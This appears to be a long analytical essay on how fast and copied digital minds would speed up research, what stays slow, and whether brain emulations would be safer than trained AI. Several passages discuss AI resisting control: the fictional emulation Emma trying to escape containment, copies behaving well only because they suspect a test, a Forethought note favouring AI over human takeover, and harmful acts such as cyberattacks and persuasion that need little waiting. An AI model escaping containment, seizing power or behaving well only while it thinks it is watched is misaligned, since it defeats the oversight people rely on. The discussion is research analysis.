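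The agents also started from years of human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. They had found a way to combine an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that reaches infinite speed. By 2023 they had made this work for the Euler equations, but only with a force that wasn't smooth. The remaining step was to do the same with a smooth force, as the prize requires. The agents' 88 hours of work came at the end of a long series of ideas, most of which people had worked out one after another.

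Credit for that last part is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI models to solve the Euler problem with a smooth force in August. Buckmaster says he heard on 3 September that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the same method. The pair had been putting their drafts into Codex, and he says OpenAI didn't answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on them. OpenAI acknowledges that it began its work after hearing a rumour, but denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before they published it. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation but says he isn't accusing anyone.

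If the agents benefited from the pair's ideas, they had much less to search through than the size of the run suggests. Even the rumour was useful, because it gave OpenAI a reason to think that AI could solve problems of this kind. Buckmaster and Alpöge's own result also shows that two people working with AI can make a lot of progress on the same kind of problem without 10,000 agents.

### One fast mind or many slow ones?

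A mind running at 100 times human speed and a group of 100 copies running at human speed both do 100 subjective hours of thinking in each clock hour. If they are given 100 unrelated tasks that each take an hour of thinking, both finish in an hour. If each task depends on the result of the one before, the fast mind still finishes in an hour, but the group needs 100 hours, as long as one copy would take alone.

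A machine that is 100 times faster can imitate the group exactly. It runs the first copy for a moment, saves it, then does the same for the other 99, passing messages between them. The group can't imitate the fast mind, because nobody can start a step until someone has finished the step it depends on. *Superintelligence 5* reaches the same conclusion but mentions diversity as a possible exception, since a group of people often has a wider range of knowledge and approaches than one person. Identical copies have little of this diversity, and a fast mind can also try different approaches at different times.

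One of Wang's experiments seems at first to contradict this. On a machine-learning task, agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and only 52.7 after 12. Teams of two agents, working for six hours each, scored about five points more for the same total working time. An agent that has settled on an approach may gain little from more time, however fast it thinks. But a fast mind could get some of the benefit of a team by returning to an earlier snapshot halfway through and starting again with notes on what it had tried. The researchers tested longer sessions only on this task, so longer sessions may help more on others.

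Speed and copying also work together. If n copies each think s times as fast as a human, and thinking is all the job requires, they finish it faster than one person by this factor:

s / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 10,000 copies share 95% of a job and the rest can't be shared, they finish about 20 times faster than one copy would. If each copy also thinks 10 times faster, they finish about 200 times faster, because speed shortens every step of the thinking, including the steps that copies can't share. It doesn't shorten laboratory work or other outside delays.

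If speed and copies cost the same, an owner would usually do better to buy speed. But signal delays between today's chips would limit an emulation to perhaps tens of times human speed, while an owner can always buy more chips to run more copies. So an owner with a very large budget would end up with a huge number of moderately fast minds. Together they could do an enormous amount of work in a day, but they would finish a long chain of reasoning no sooner than one of them could alone.

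Large groups can also be slow to react. *Superintelligence 5* observes that companies and governments tend to move slowly compared with the people in them. A shop can stop a thief quickly because it has already hired someone and told them what to do, so no group decision is needed at that moment. Ten thousand copies could likewise follow a plan quickly but might take a long time to agree on a new one.

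The history of science offers some evidence about the effect of adding more minds, though it is hard to interpret. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter describes counting major advances in science and technology in four published lists. The number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, about as much as the number of scientists grew. The commenter blames poor organisation, because scientists can't read or even hear about most of what others discover. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Lists of great advances also have limited room, so the total may stay flat even if scientists discover more. Copies that share information well could do much better than human scientists have if organisation is the main problem, but they will run into the same difficulty if the remaining problems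 are simply harder.

### Which problems suit copies?

Copies are most useful when there are many separate things to try and an easy, reliable way to tell whether one has worked. Searching for a security flaw in a large program is a good example, because each copy can examine a different part of the code and it doesn't take an expert to tell whether an attack got in. Copies also suit work that is simply large, such as finding every mention of one chemical in a million pages, because they can read the pages in any order.

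Copies are less useful for a long argument in which each step depends on the last, and for decisions that no one can check. If a government asked 1,000 copies whether to sign a treaty, it might receive 1,000 well-written memos that mostly agreed, and officials would still have to judge the reasoning themselves. The copies could look up facts quickly, but they couldn't provide 1,000 independent opinions.

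People can sometimes make a problem more suitable for many copies by inventing a better test. Before computers could check proofs, experts would have had to read a thousand long manuscripts to judge a thousand attempts at a theorem. With the proof checker Lean, a computer can reject the failures, although, as Quanta Magazine points out, a person still has to make sure the statement it checks is the one mathematicians meant. Many scientists and engineers would like similar tests in their fields, and each one they build will give large groups of copies more to do.

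Some of the problems that suit copies best are dangerous. One of Wang's 12 tasks was to exploit a web browser flaw that the browser's makers had already fixed. On a scale from 0 to 16, a single agent scored 3.75 on average and a team of ten scored 5.40. The best of ten such teams did about 17% better than the best of 100 separate agents. Wang and colleagues warn that safety tests of single agents may underestimate what parallel teams can do. A developer who tests one copy of a model before release could miss an ability that appears only when someone runs a hundred.

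## What stays slow however fast the mind thinks?

Experiments, construction, official decisions and deliveries take about as long however fast anyone thinks. A digital mind running at 100 times human speed would still have to wait for them, so on most practical problems it would get results much less than 100 times as fast as a human would.

Suppose a research project takes k rounds, and in each round a researcher thinks for a time t and then waits a time w for a result. With a speed-up of s, the project takes:

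total time = k × (t/s + w)

If a biologist needs ten rounds, each with a week of thought and a four-week experiment, the project takes 50 weeks. A mind that thinks 100 times as fast finishes in just over 40 weeks, and thinking even faster can't bring that below 40. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of limit, with work that copies can't share in place of waiting.

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), makes the same point with an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. He suggests asking how much a task would gain from more intelligence, and what else would limit it. The limits he lists include the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems that are too complex to predict, human institutions and the laws of physics.

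### Proofs and proteins

Some problems involve almost no waiting. OpenAI's agents could solve the Navier–Stokes problem within days partly because a computer could check the proof, so nobody needed a laboratory.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many medicines are proteins that work by binding (sticking) to another protein in the body. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 24 November 2026, reports that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins using reasoning and code. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind five human targets. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test.

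A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the designs and tested whether they bound their targets. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 35 (10.9%) did, and notes that a protein that binds is still far from being a working drug. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 compares this with the 19% that the specialised model RFdiffusion achieved in its original paper, although that was a separate experiment (*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, 2026). The success rate was much higher when GPT-6 redesigned parts of existing proteins. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 (70%) bound their targets.

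A computer had already selected all 322 designs, and about nine in ten still failed. Nobody could have found the 35 that worked by thinking longer about the list with the same tools. OpenAI has a newer internal model that scores 43.7% on a computer-scored design test, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but its designs also need laboratory tests.

A low success rate doesn't necessarily slow the work. If each design has a 10.9% chance of binding, a batch of 40 has a 99% chance of containing at least one that binds, and a laboratory can test all 40 together. At a 70% success rate, four designs would be enough. The better designer would save materials, but the test would take about as long, so it would save much time only if it needed fewer rounds of testing.

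### Living cells

Amodei, who trained as a biologist, writes that experiments on cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human experiments years or even decades. He blames some of the delay in clinical trials on bureaucracy, but thinks more of it comes from drugs that barely work, because researchers need a large study to detect a small benefit. Effective treatments get through sooner. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei argues that two would have been enough. To a mind running at 100 times human speed, nine months would feel like 75 years.

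Brain emulation would run into the same delays. Modellers need to know how neurons change as they learn, and the most direct way to find out is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, then preserve them and examine their chemistry. The neurons take one to three months to mature before the experiment can begin. More money would pay for more dishes but would not make the cells mature sooner. Preserving a human brain and preparing it for scanning would take several more weeks of chemistry.

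Modellers would also want a working neuron model before trying it on a whole mouse brain, and a convincing mouse emulation before scanning a human brain. By one rough estimate from 2026, even a superintelligent AI would need at least six months, and probably more than a year, to produce the first human emulation.

### Factories, distance and other people

Hanson expects the economy to grow much faster in a world of emulations, but he writes that their speed alone "should not much increase growth". Thinking faster doesn't by itself provide more machines, materials or energy. Growth would speed up mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make other equipment. He estimates that the economy would double every few weeks, based partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods.

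Even rapid economic growth would feel slow to the emulations. If the economy doubled every three weeks, each doubling would feel like about 58 years to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, or growth of 1.2% a year. A half-hour drive across a city would feel like three weeks. Hanson therefore expects fast emulations to make most things locally and have little interest in space travel.

Distance also affects conversation. Hanson calculates that minds running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. A signal travelling at the speed of light covers the 30-kilometre round trip in a tenth of a millisecond, which feels like a tenth of a second to such a mind. The distance shrinks in proportion to speed:

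greatest comfortable distance ≈ 15,000 km / s

Today's chips might allow an emulation a speed-up of about five at most. At that speed the limit is 3,000 kilometres, so signal delay would hardly matter. At a speed-up of a million, the limit is 15 metres. Minds further apart than that could still work together, but they would have to exchange messages rather than hold a meeting.

Waiting for people might be the most common delay. If an official takes 12 hours to answer an email, a mind running at 100 times human speed waits 50 subjective days for the reply. Courts, parliaments and regulators are slower still, partly by design, because people need time to object. A digital mind would have to wait for a court hearing even if it had prepared its case perfectly.

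### Can a fast mind avoid the waiting?

A clever researcher can learn more from each experiment. If the biologist's project needed three rounds instead of ten, the fast mind would finish in about 12 weeks instead of 40. It could use its spare thinking time to plan each experiment more carefully, and it could run several at once.

Amodei thinks biology has a lot to gain from this. He estimates that more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. He thinks some of these could have come much earlier. Biologists have known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many such discoveries don't depend on one another, so copies could pursue them at the same time.

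He guesses that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat and improve them. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks the delay stays roughly constant however much work goes on in parallel, so it takes up much more of a single year than of a decade.

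Simulation could replace some experiments, but it isn't always cheaper. With current methods, simulating the molecules at a synapse to learn how it changes costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as measuring the change in a laboratory. Better methods could make simulation the cheaper option. Researchers would still need to check the results against real experiments, because a simulation built on a wrong assumption can give wrong answers however fast it runs.

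A digital mind without hands could have people do physical work for it. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) judges reasoning alone to be enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The other eight include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. Amodei expects AI to control laboratory robots or to tell human staff which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory does now.

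In an online discussion of Amodei's essay, one commenter argues that using human-like robots instead of people could make experiments at least ten times faster. That is plausible where technicians cause most of the delay, but a robot can't make cells grow ten times faster. Another commenter doubts that anyone can be sure these delays are unavoidable, since AI could put much more thought into the problem than people ever have. Amodei partly agrees. He expects the obstacles to slow AI badly at first, but he thinks it will find more and more ways around them over time.

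### Does AI research have to wait for more computers?

The dispute over these limits matters most for AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, a version of Good's intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve only their software, without new chips. This would involve no cells or factories, but AI researchers would still have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power.

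Epoch AI's 2025 essay argues that limited computing power would probably stop the acceleration early. Once the AI researchers were using all the available computing power, they would have to wait for people to make and install more chips. AI could speed that up, but only by spreading through the whole chip industry and its suppliers.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies using a standard formula from economics. Let Y be the pace of software progress, L the amount of research labour and K the computing power, with all three equal to 1 today:

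Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If ρ is below zero and K stays at 1, progress cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's pace, however many researchers there are and however fast they think. The table shows the formula's results for increasing amounts of labour.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
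| −0.4 | 2.4 times as fast | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 109 | 1,024 |

Epoch AI's example, an estimate from American manufacturing, corresponds roughly to the top row. Forethought, a research group, thinks the value for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two, so applying them to a millionfold increase is a huge extrapolation. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. And with better algorithms, experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them.

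Sceptics answer that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models, and those don't get cheaper. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked at how four leading AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. They found that labour could easily replace computing if they counted raw computing power, but could hardly replace it at all if they counted near-full-size experiments.

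The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. Forethought points out that full-size experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, while software progress hasn't slowed. That is a good reason to doubt that such experiments are essential, but it doesn't show that researchers could manage with no increase in computing power.

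Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reports that some software improvements work much better in larger models. In one comparison, replacing an older network design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 6.3 times as efficient at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computing power. Some of what looks like progress from new ideas may therefore come from the growing size of the models, and that part would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing.

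The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software within a year, with no new hardware. Epoch AI's 2026 article predicts that computing power will be a serious limit but still gives such a gain about a 15% chance. A later review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), calls the evidence on computing power mixed. It concludes that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but were probably approaching it.

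Even in the most cautious row of the table, software could improve more than five times as fast as it does today. That pace might not last, because new ideas would get harder to find, but several years of progress in one year would be a large change. Further progress would depend on chips and electricity. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists shortages of both among the most credible reasons AI's growth might fall below its current trend.

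### Which harmful acts have to wait?

A digital mind that wanted to build an army of robots would have to wait for almost everything described here, including mines, factories and power stations, and people would have plenty of chances to notice. Biological weapons require less construction but still need materials, a laboratory and time. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model outscored every previously tested model on three of four tests of biological knowledge. Such knowledge improves an attacker's plans, but someone still has to carry them out, and the protein results suggest that many new designs would fail.

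Some of the longest delays wouldn't apply to an attacker, though. Clinical trials and safety approvals are meant to show that a product works and does no harm, so a person or AI trying to cause harm can skip them. The law also slows an attacker less than someone who obeys it. A fast mind might therefore take ten years to bring a new medicine to patients but much less time to make something dangerous.

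Attacks on computers involve the least waiting, because an attacker can often test them on a private copy of the target's software and see each result at once. In the formula at the start of this section, w is close to zero, so the work speeds up almost as much as the thinking does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) rates that model "Critical" for cybersecurity, partly because it can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks. The model scored 100% on a test of attacks using known flaws, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

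Such attacks can cause physical damage without anyone building anything, because computers already control power grids, water supplies and hospital equipment. Some steps would still take time. An attacker may have to wait for an employee to open an email, or work slowly to avoid setting off an alarm.

Persuasion also requires no factory, but each conversation has to go at the listener's pace. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed can't persuade anyone 1,000 times faster, but it can spend hours of subjective time on each reply, and its copies can talk to a million people at once. It might also persuade someone to do physical work for it. Convincing the people who run a factory to co-operate could take an afternoon, while building a new one would take years.

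## Would a mind copied from a person be safer than other AI?

A faithful copy of a decent person would probably start out safer than an AI whose aims nobody has managed to check. But the first emulations may not be faithful, and even a faithful copy could change once it had great power, had lived through centuries of subjective time or could edit its own brain. Testing the copy thoroughly might also mean treating a person very badly. And trained AI is so far ahead that emulations will probably arrive too late to replace it.

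### The case for copying a person

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argues that it is hard to design a safe mind from scratch. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) A very capable mind would rearrange the world to suit its goals, and most rearrangements on that scale would kill us. Values differ a great deal even between animal species, and designed minds could differ much more, so few of the possible designs would be safe. An emulation would start close to a safe design, because it would be a copy of someone who already cares about other people.

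Salamon also calls emulations a relatively known quantity. People have a lot of experience with people, so developers could work out many safety measures before the first emulation existed. 80,000 Hours, in *Whole brain emulation* (2022), adds that we would probably have some warning, since researchers are very likely to emulate a worm before a human.

A copied mind could also be tested many times from the same starting point. To find out whether an emulated accountant would steal, a bank could start 1,000 copies from one snapshot, offer each a slightly different chance to take money, and watch. No copy would remember the earlier tests. If none of them stole, the bank could be 95% confident that the true rate in situations like these was below 0.3%. That still allows up to 3,000 thefts in a million such chances, and the tests would be weak evidence about temptations the bank didn't think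 of. Salamon suggests giving emulations that pass such tests narrow, carefully planned roles, and compares the result to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard can watch every inmate.

Developers can also restart a trained AI from a saved state and test it as often as they like, so repeated testing doesn't favour emulations. The advantages of emulations are the human values they start with and our familiarity with human minds. Even the second is debatable. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo from 2026, argues that researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have put far more work into designing and testing the language model. Familiarity with people helps us predict what an ordinary person will do in an ordinary situation, but an emulation would be in a situation that no person has ever experienced.

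### Small errors in how the brain learns

An emulation has to copy both how neurons respond from moment to moment and how they change over hours and days. The moment-to-moment responses seem fairly robust. As *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out, patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak.

The rules for change look much more delicate. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, alter people's emotional reactions. Benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, make it harder to form memories. Changing one building block of the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore hold a sensible conversation but eventually resemble a long-term heavy drug user, with a different personality and less control over its emotions. The memo's author thinks uploading someone could easily produce a person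 who is "effectively drunk or insane".

A subtle error in an emulation is more dangerous than an obvious one because developers might not notice it before putting the emulation to work. They would never release an emulation that spoke nonsense, but one might pass a month of tests, be given a job, and grow callous in its second year.

Researchers would struggle to get the rules right in advance, because they would need to watch particular synapses change over days in an intact brain, and the methods that show synapses clearly enough destroy the tissue. Testing the finished emulation takes at least as long as the error takes to appear. At five times human speed, a fault that shows up after a year of experience takes 73 days to find and costs about $70 million in computing at the prices given earlier. The developers also couldn't compare the emulation with the original person, because scanning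 destroys that person's brain.

According to MIT's McGovern Institute, there is no scientific consensus on how close a copy has to be to count as "good enough", and people could harm themselves by giving up their health or independence for a digital model that isn't really them.

If the first human emulation combines data from many brains, as Schons expects, developers will be tempted to fill the remaining gaps with machine learning, adjusting the model until it behaves well. Those parts would reflect whatever the training rewarded, so the more of them there are, the less reason there is to expect human values. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, thinks a cruder technology would probably arrive before faithful copying and produce "a distorted human-ish mind".

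### Would its values last?

*Value drift* is a gradual change in what a mind wants. It happens to everyone, but usually slowly and around friends, relatives and colleagues who notice and object.

A fast emulation could change a great deal before anyone outside noticed. At 1,000 times human speed, it would live through ten subjective years in under four days, and at five times human speed, in two years. It would find conversation with ordinary people painfully slow and could talk easily only with other emulations running at its own speed. The owner could provide these companions, but each would cost as much to run as the first emulation. 80,000 Hours doubts that human motives would necessarily survive in such an alien environment, and no human has yet lived in conditions similar enough to tell us much.

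Editing the brain is riskier still. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", meaning a program so tangled that changing one part can upset another. An emulation that wanted to be more intelligent could still improve by trial and error, making many altered copies and keeping the best. It wouldn't know why the best copy was better, or what else had changed. Suppose each alteration has a 1% chance of damaging the mind's values in a way that nobody detects. The chance that they are still intact after n alterations is:

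0.99ⁿ

Suppose each alteration to a copied mind had a 1% chance of damaging its values. The chance that its values would survive 100 alterations would be about 37%. If better tests caught nine out of ten of these faults, it would be about 90%. The real risk would vary from one alteration to the next. A more intelligent mind might learn to improve itself without damaging its values, in which case the danger would be greatest early on. But a mind whose values had already changed might see no reason to change them back.

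Some alterations might be useful because they made the mind less human. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told a workshop about an "uncanny valley" of emulations that are highly capable but not quite human. Tallinn asked what would happen if an emulation gained some other advantage by giving up part of its humanity. For example, an emulated trader that felt no guilt or boredom might make more money, and its owner might not mind that those feelings were gone.

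Restarting an emulation from a snapshot would keep it rested, and Shulman points out that it would also prevent drift, because each copy would end before experience could change its values. Owners would have to accept either some drift or an emulation that never improves. Restarting would also preserve any flaw in the snapshot that the tests missed.

### What competition would favour

The first emulations wouldn't be copies of typical people. Since scanning destroys the brain, volunteers would either be dying or unusually willing to take risks. Anyone who agreed to experiments on copies of their mind would also have to accept that many of the copies would come out damaged. Cautious people might refuse for both reasons, although caution is desirable in a powerful mind.

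A market in emulated labour would add a stronger pressure. Shulman describes owners making more copies until an emulation's wages barely cover the rent on its hardware. At that point, even a small difference in productivity decides who can afford to exist. Suppose the copies of one emulation multiply 5% more than the rest each time the economy doubles. If they start with a share p of the population, then after n doublings:

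share ÷ (1 − share) = p ÷ (1 − p) × 1.05ⁿ

They would grow from 1% of the population to half of it in 94 doublings of the economy. If it doubled every three weeks, in line with Hanson's estimate, that would take a little over five years.

Competition could produce a population of strange, compliant emulations even if no owner wanted one. Shulman expects emulations that accept deletion to have an advantage, because their owners can restart them at their best whenever it suits. He also warns that if a software change raised output but also increased the risk of insanity or altered values, owners might have to adopt it or go out of business.

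All of this assumes that emulations are cheap and that nobody regulates them. If an emulation costs hundreds of times more than a trained AI for the same work, employers will buy the trained AI, and competitive pressure will act on it instead. Shulman advises choosing carefully which people to copy first, testing the emulations, and encouraging their better qualities before competition has much effect.

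### Are people safe with power?

Human values have drawbacks, which Salamon acknowledges in the talk with a picture of marching soldiers. 80,000 Hours also notes that people can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel. An emulation with a perfect copy of a dictator's values would act on those values faster than the dictator could.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) goes further, leaning towards the view that people should prefer an AI takeover of the world to a human one. It describes itself as a rough research note. It argues that evolution rewarded selfishness whenever our ancestors could get away with it, whereas developers can watch an AI throughout its training and try to reward only good behaviour. It also argues that people sometimes hurt others out of revenge or for pleasure, which seems less likely in an AI.

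Most people and most AI systems wouldn't seize power, though, so the comparison should be between those that would. Suppose people's scores for how moral they are follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1. Suppose AI systems' scores also follow a bell curve, but with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If only minds scoring below −2 seize power, the people who do so average −2.4 and the AI systems average −2.9. The AI systems that seize power would be worse than the people who do, even though AI systems are more moral on average, because their values vary more.

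The Forethought note argues that a sharp line like this is misleading. Whether a mind seizes power may depend more on its respect for law and other people's freedom than on its long-term goals, so an AI could take over and still want fairly good things. The note also argues that people who seize power are likely to be much worse than average. But it relies on how pleasant AI systems were to talk to in early 2025, and it concedes that later systems would learn more from automated tasks that reward getting the job done. One online commenter on the note recalls that people who had considered the question before mostly concluded that human takeover would probably be better than AI takeover.

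How safe an emulation is depends a lot on who chooses the person to copy. A careful committee could look for someone with a long record of giving up power when asked. A company founder who ordered a copy of themselves would not have been screened this way, and the founder may well be the person paying for the project.

### What would testing do to the person?

If an emulation is conscious, the procedures that make it safe would be done to someone who experiences them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, explore this through Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company called OpenMind builds in the 2080s from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma spends the equivalent of millions of years in confused states like dreaming or psychosis before she can think coherently and the safety work begins.

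| What OpenMind wants | What it does to Emma |
|---|---|
| To see how she acts when she feels free | Makes her believe she has escaped, then offers her fake chances to copy herself or kill her enemies |
| To remove unwanted thoughts | Causes fear and stress whenever she has them, until she stops |
| To know that her values survive hardship | Puts her through betrayal, bereavement and social exclusion |
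| To keep her productive | Returns her to an earlier state instead of letting her sleep or grow old |
| To keep her contained | Watches her thoughts and stops every attempt to leave |

After each bad choice, OpenMind erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in the story, including deception, brainwashing, unpaid work and the destruction of many earlier Emmas. They argue that a developer who wants to make an emulation safe has a reason to commit each of these wrongs, and that it would be hard to avoid them all, though they don't predict that anyone will commit all ten.

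OpenMind could try to make up for the harm by giving Emma a great deal of pleasure afterwards. Bradley and Saad reply, following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. The compensation would also go to the final Emma, while many of the earlier Emmas would have been deleted without any.

OpenMind could also try to create an Emma who agrees to everything. But she could only agree after the company had shaped her opinions, and she couldn't give informed consent to tests that depend on her not knowing about them. OpenMind's best defence is probably that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise develop the technology first. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way, together they create the race they each fear. That is a good reason for companies to make an agreement, but it does little to help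 a company that can't get its rivals to sign.

Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that Emma is conscious and has interests that matter morally, though many people will doubt that software can suffer. They think it unreasonable to put the chance that her interests matter as much as a person's below 1%. Even a 1% chance matters, because one stage of her testing lasts about 10 million subjective years, and 1% of that is 100,000 years, or 1,250 lifetimes of 80 years. The problem could begin well before the first human emulation, because researchers will probably run a great many emulated mice before they try a person. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals.

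Trained AI raises this difficulty too, because it might also be conscious. An AI very unlike us is less likely to suffer in ways we would recognise, but it might suffer in ways we can't imagine. The conflict is sharpest for emulations because their similarity to people is both the best reason to trust them and the best reason not to test them this way. Salamon accepts that moral objections might prevent such tests. If the law forbade them, developers would have to rely more on their choice of person and the accuracy of the copy.

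Bradley and Saad suggest delaying advanced systems of both kinds until there is a plan for safety and fair treatment. One of their milder proposals is a tax that rises with the evidence that a system has moral interests and with how badly its owner would be treating it if it did. Enforcing the tax would require inspectors who could see what a company was doing on its own computers.

### Why mistreatment could lead to resistance

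An AI with strange goals might resist correction because correction would stop it from achieving those goals. A faithful copy of a decent, well-treated person would have less reason to resist. But if its owner deceived it, locked it up and deleted its predecessors, it would have the same reasons to resist as any prisoner.

Emma tries to escape when she learns where she is. She also starts to believe that it is wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, and OpenMind deletes the belief so that she won't fight back. Many people of good character would react the same way, so neither reaction is a copying error. Some people would take greater risks to save others than to save themselves. Kindness might therefore make an emulation harder to control if its owner planned to delete copies it cared about.

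Deception would also make cooperation harder. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 copies that seem to have escaped are really in a test. A copy with no other clues should put the chance that it is in a test at 99.9%, and may behave well for that reason alone. This would help keep it in check, but the owner couldn't tell whether it was decent or only careful. An honest offer of wages or freedom in return for help would also fail, because the emulation would have good reason to suspect another test.

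Nobody has evidence from real emulations, so this argument relies on how human captives behave, and many of them obey. An owner with full control of a brain might also manage to remove its wish to resist. But each belief the owner deletes makes the emulation less like the person it was copied from, and that likeness was the reason for trusting it. So treating emulations well would probably make them safer, as well as being right, at least while their owners can't be sure of controlling them.

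### Should emulations come before other AI?

Salamon and Shulman argue for developing emulations first mainly because emulated researchers would have more time to work on safety. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader of an AI race had a similar lead and used it to run emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to make more advanced AI safe. Computers would also seem slower to them, so an AI program running 100 times faster than a human would appear to run at normal speed to a researcher who was equally fast.

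This benefit depends heavily on the speed-up. If emulations ran about five times faster than people, as today's chips might allow, four years of real time would give them only 20 years of thinking. The benefit also depends on the leader spending that time on safety instead of extending the lead. And the work would have to be mostly thinking, since experiments on large AI models would still take days or weeks of real time.

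*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) also favours early emulation, but for a different reason. Earlier computers would be slower, so the first emulations would have less of an advantage over people and society would change more gradually. This is in tension with Salamon's argument, because emulations slow enough to give everyone time to adjust would be too slow to turn a four-year lead into thousands of years.

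Bostrom worries that research into copying a brain would first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows ideas from the brain without reproducing it. Scientists would learn some of the brain's principles before they could make a complete copy, and programmers could use those principles to build AI. Bostrom thinks this is one of the worse routes to advanced AI because it could succeed without anyone fully understanding the result. Salamon grants that faster computers, better brain scans and better models of neurons would all help brain-like AI as well as emulation.

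*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post, extends this worry into a general objection to the research. It argues that researchers would be able to emulate parts of a brain, such as a patch of cortex or the way a neuron changes over weeks, long before a whole one. If these partial emulations were useful, AI companies would copy them to build more capable systems with no human values, and if they weren't, the project would still have far to go. On this view, the research does harm until it succeeds completely, which most projects won't do.

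The strength of the objection depends on how much useful knowledge the research reveals before anyone succeeds in copying a brain. At the 2019 workshop that Wiley describes, Sandberg and Randal Koene, the founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, doubted it would reveal much, since people can copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. The post's author thinks no project could succeed that way in practice, because researchers will have to keep simplifying, which requires understanding.

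A commenter below the post agrees about projects that aim for a complete emulation but defends mapping the brain's wiring. The commenter thinks the cortex uses roughly one method of learning throughout, so thousands of small studies have already revealed most of what a large map could show about it. Our innate drives, including compassion, come from a few thousand small groups of neurons elsewhere, each with its own job. At the current rate of about ten groups a year, describing them all would take centuries, and a complete map would show scientists which to study first. If the commenter is right, people would learn more from the map about making AI kind than about making it clever. The post's author replies that many researchers have promised a lot of safety in exchange for a little extra capability, with bad results, and that funders can't tell which promises to believe.

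Trained AI has reached its present level with little help from brain scans, so researchers may have less left to learn from the brain than Bostrom feared in 2014. Partial emulations would be very dangerous only if the brain learns in some much better way that AI researchers haven't found.

Even a complete success would leave a second problem. 80,000 Hours points out that emulations might be less intelligent than other forms of AI, so people might go on to build those as well. Humanity would then face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Let a be the risk of catastrophe from going straight to advanced AI, e the risk from emulations, and a′ the risk from advanced AI if emulations arrive before it. Emulations first is the safer order only if:

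(1 − e)(1 − a′) > 1 − a

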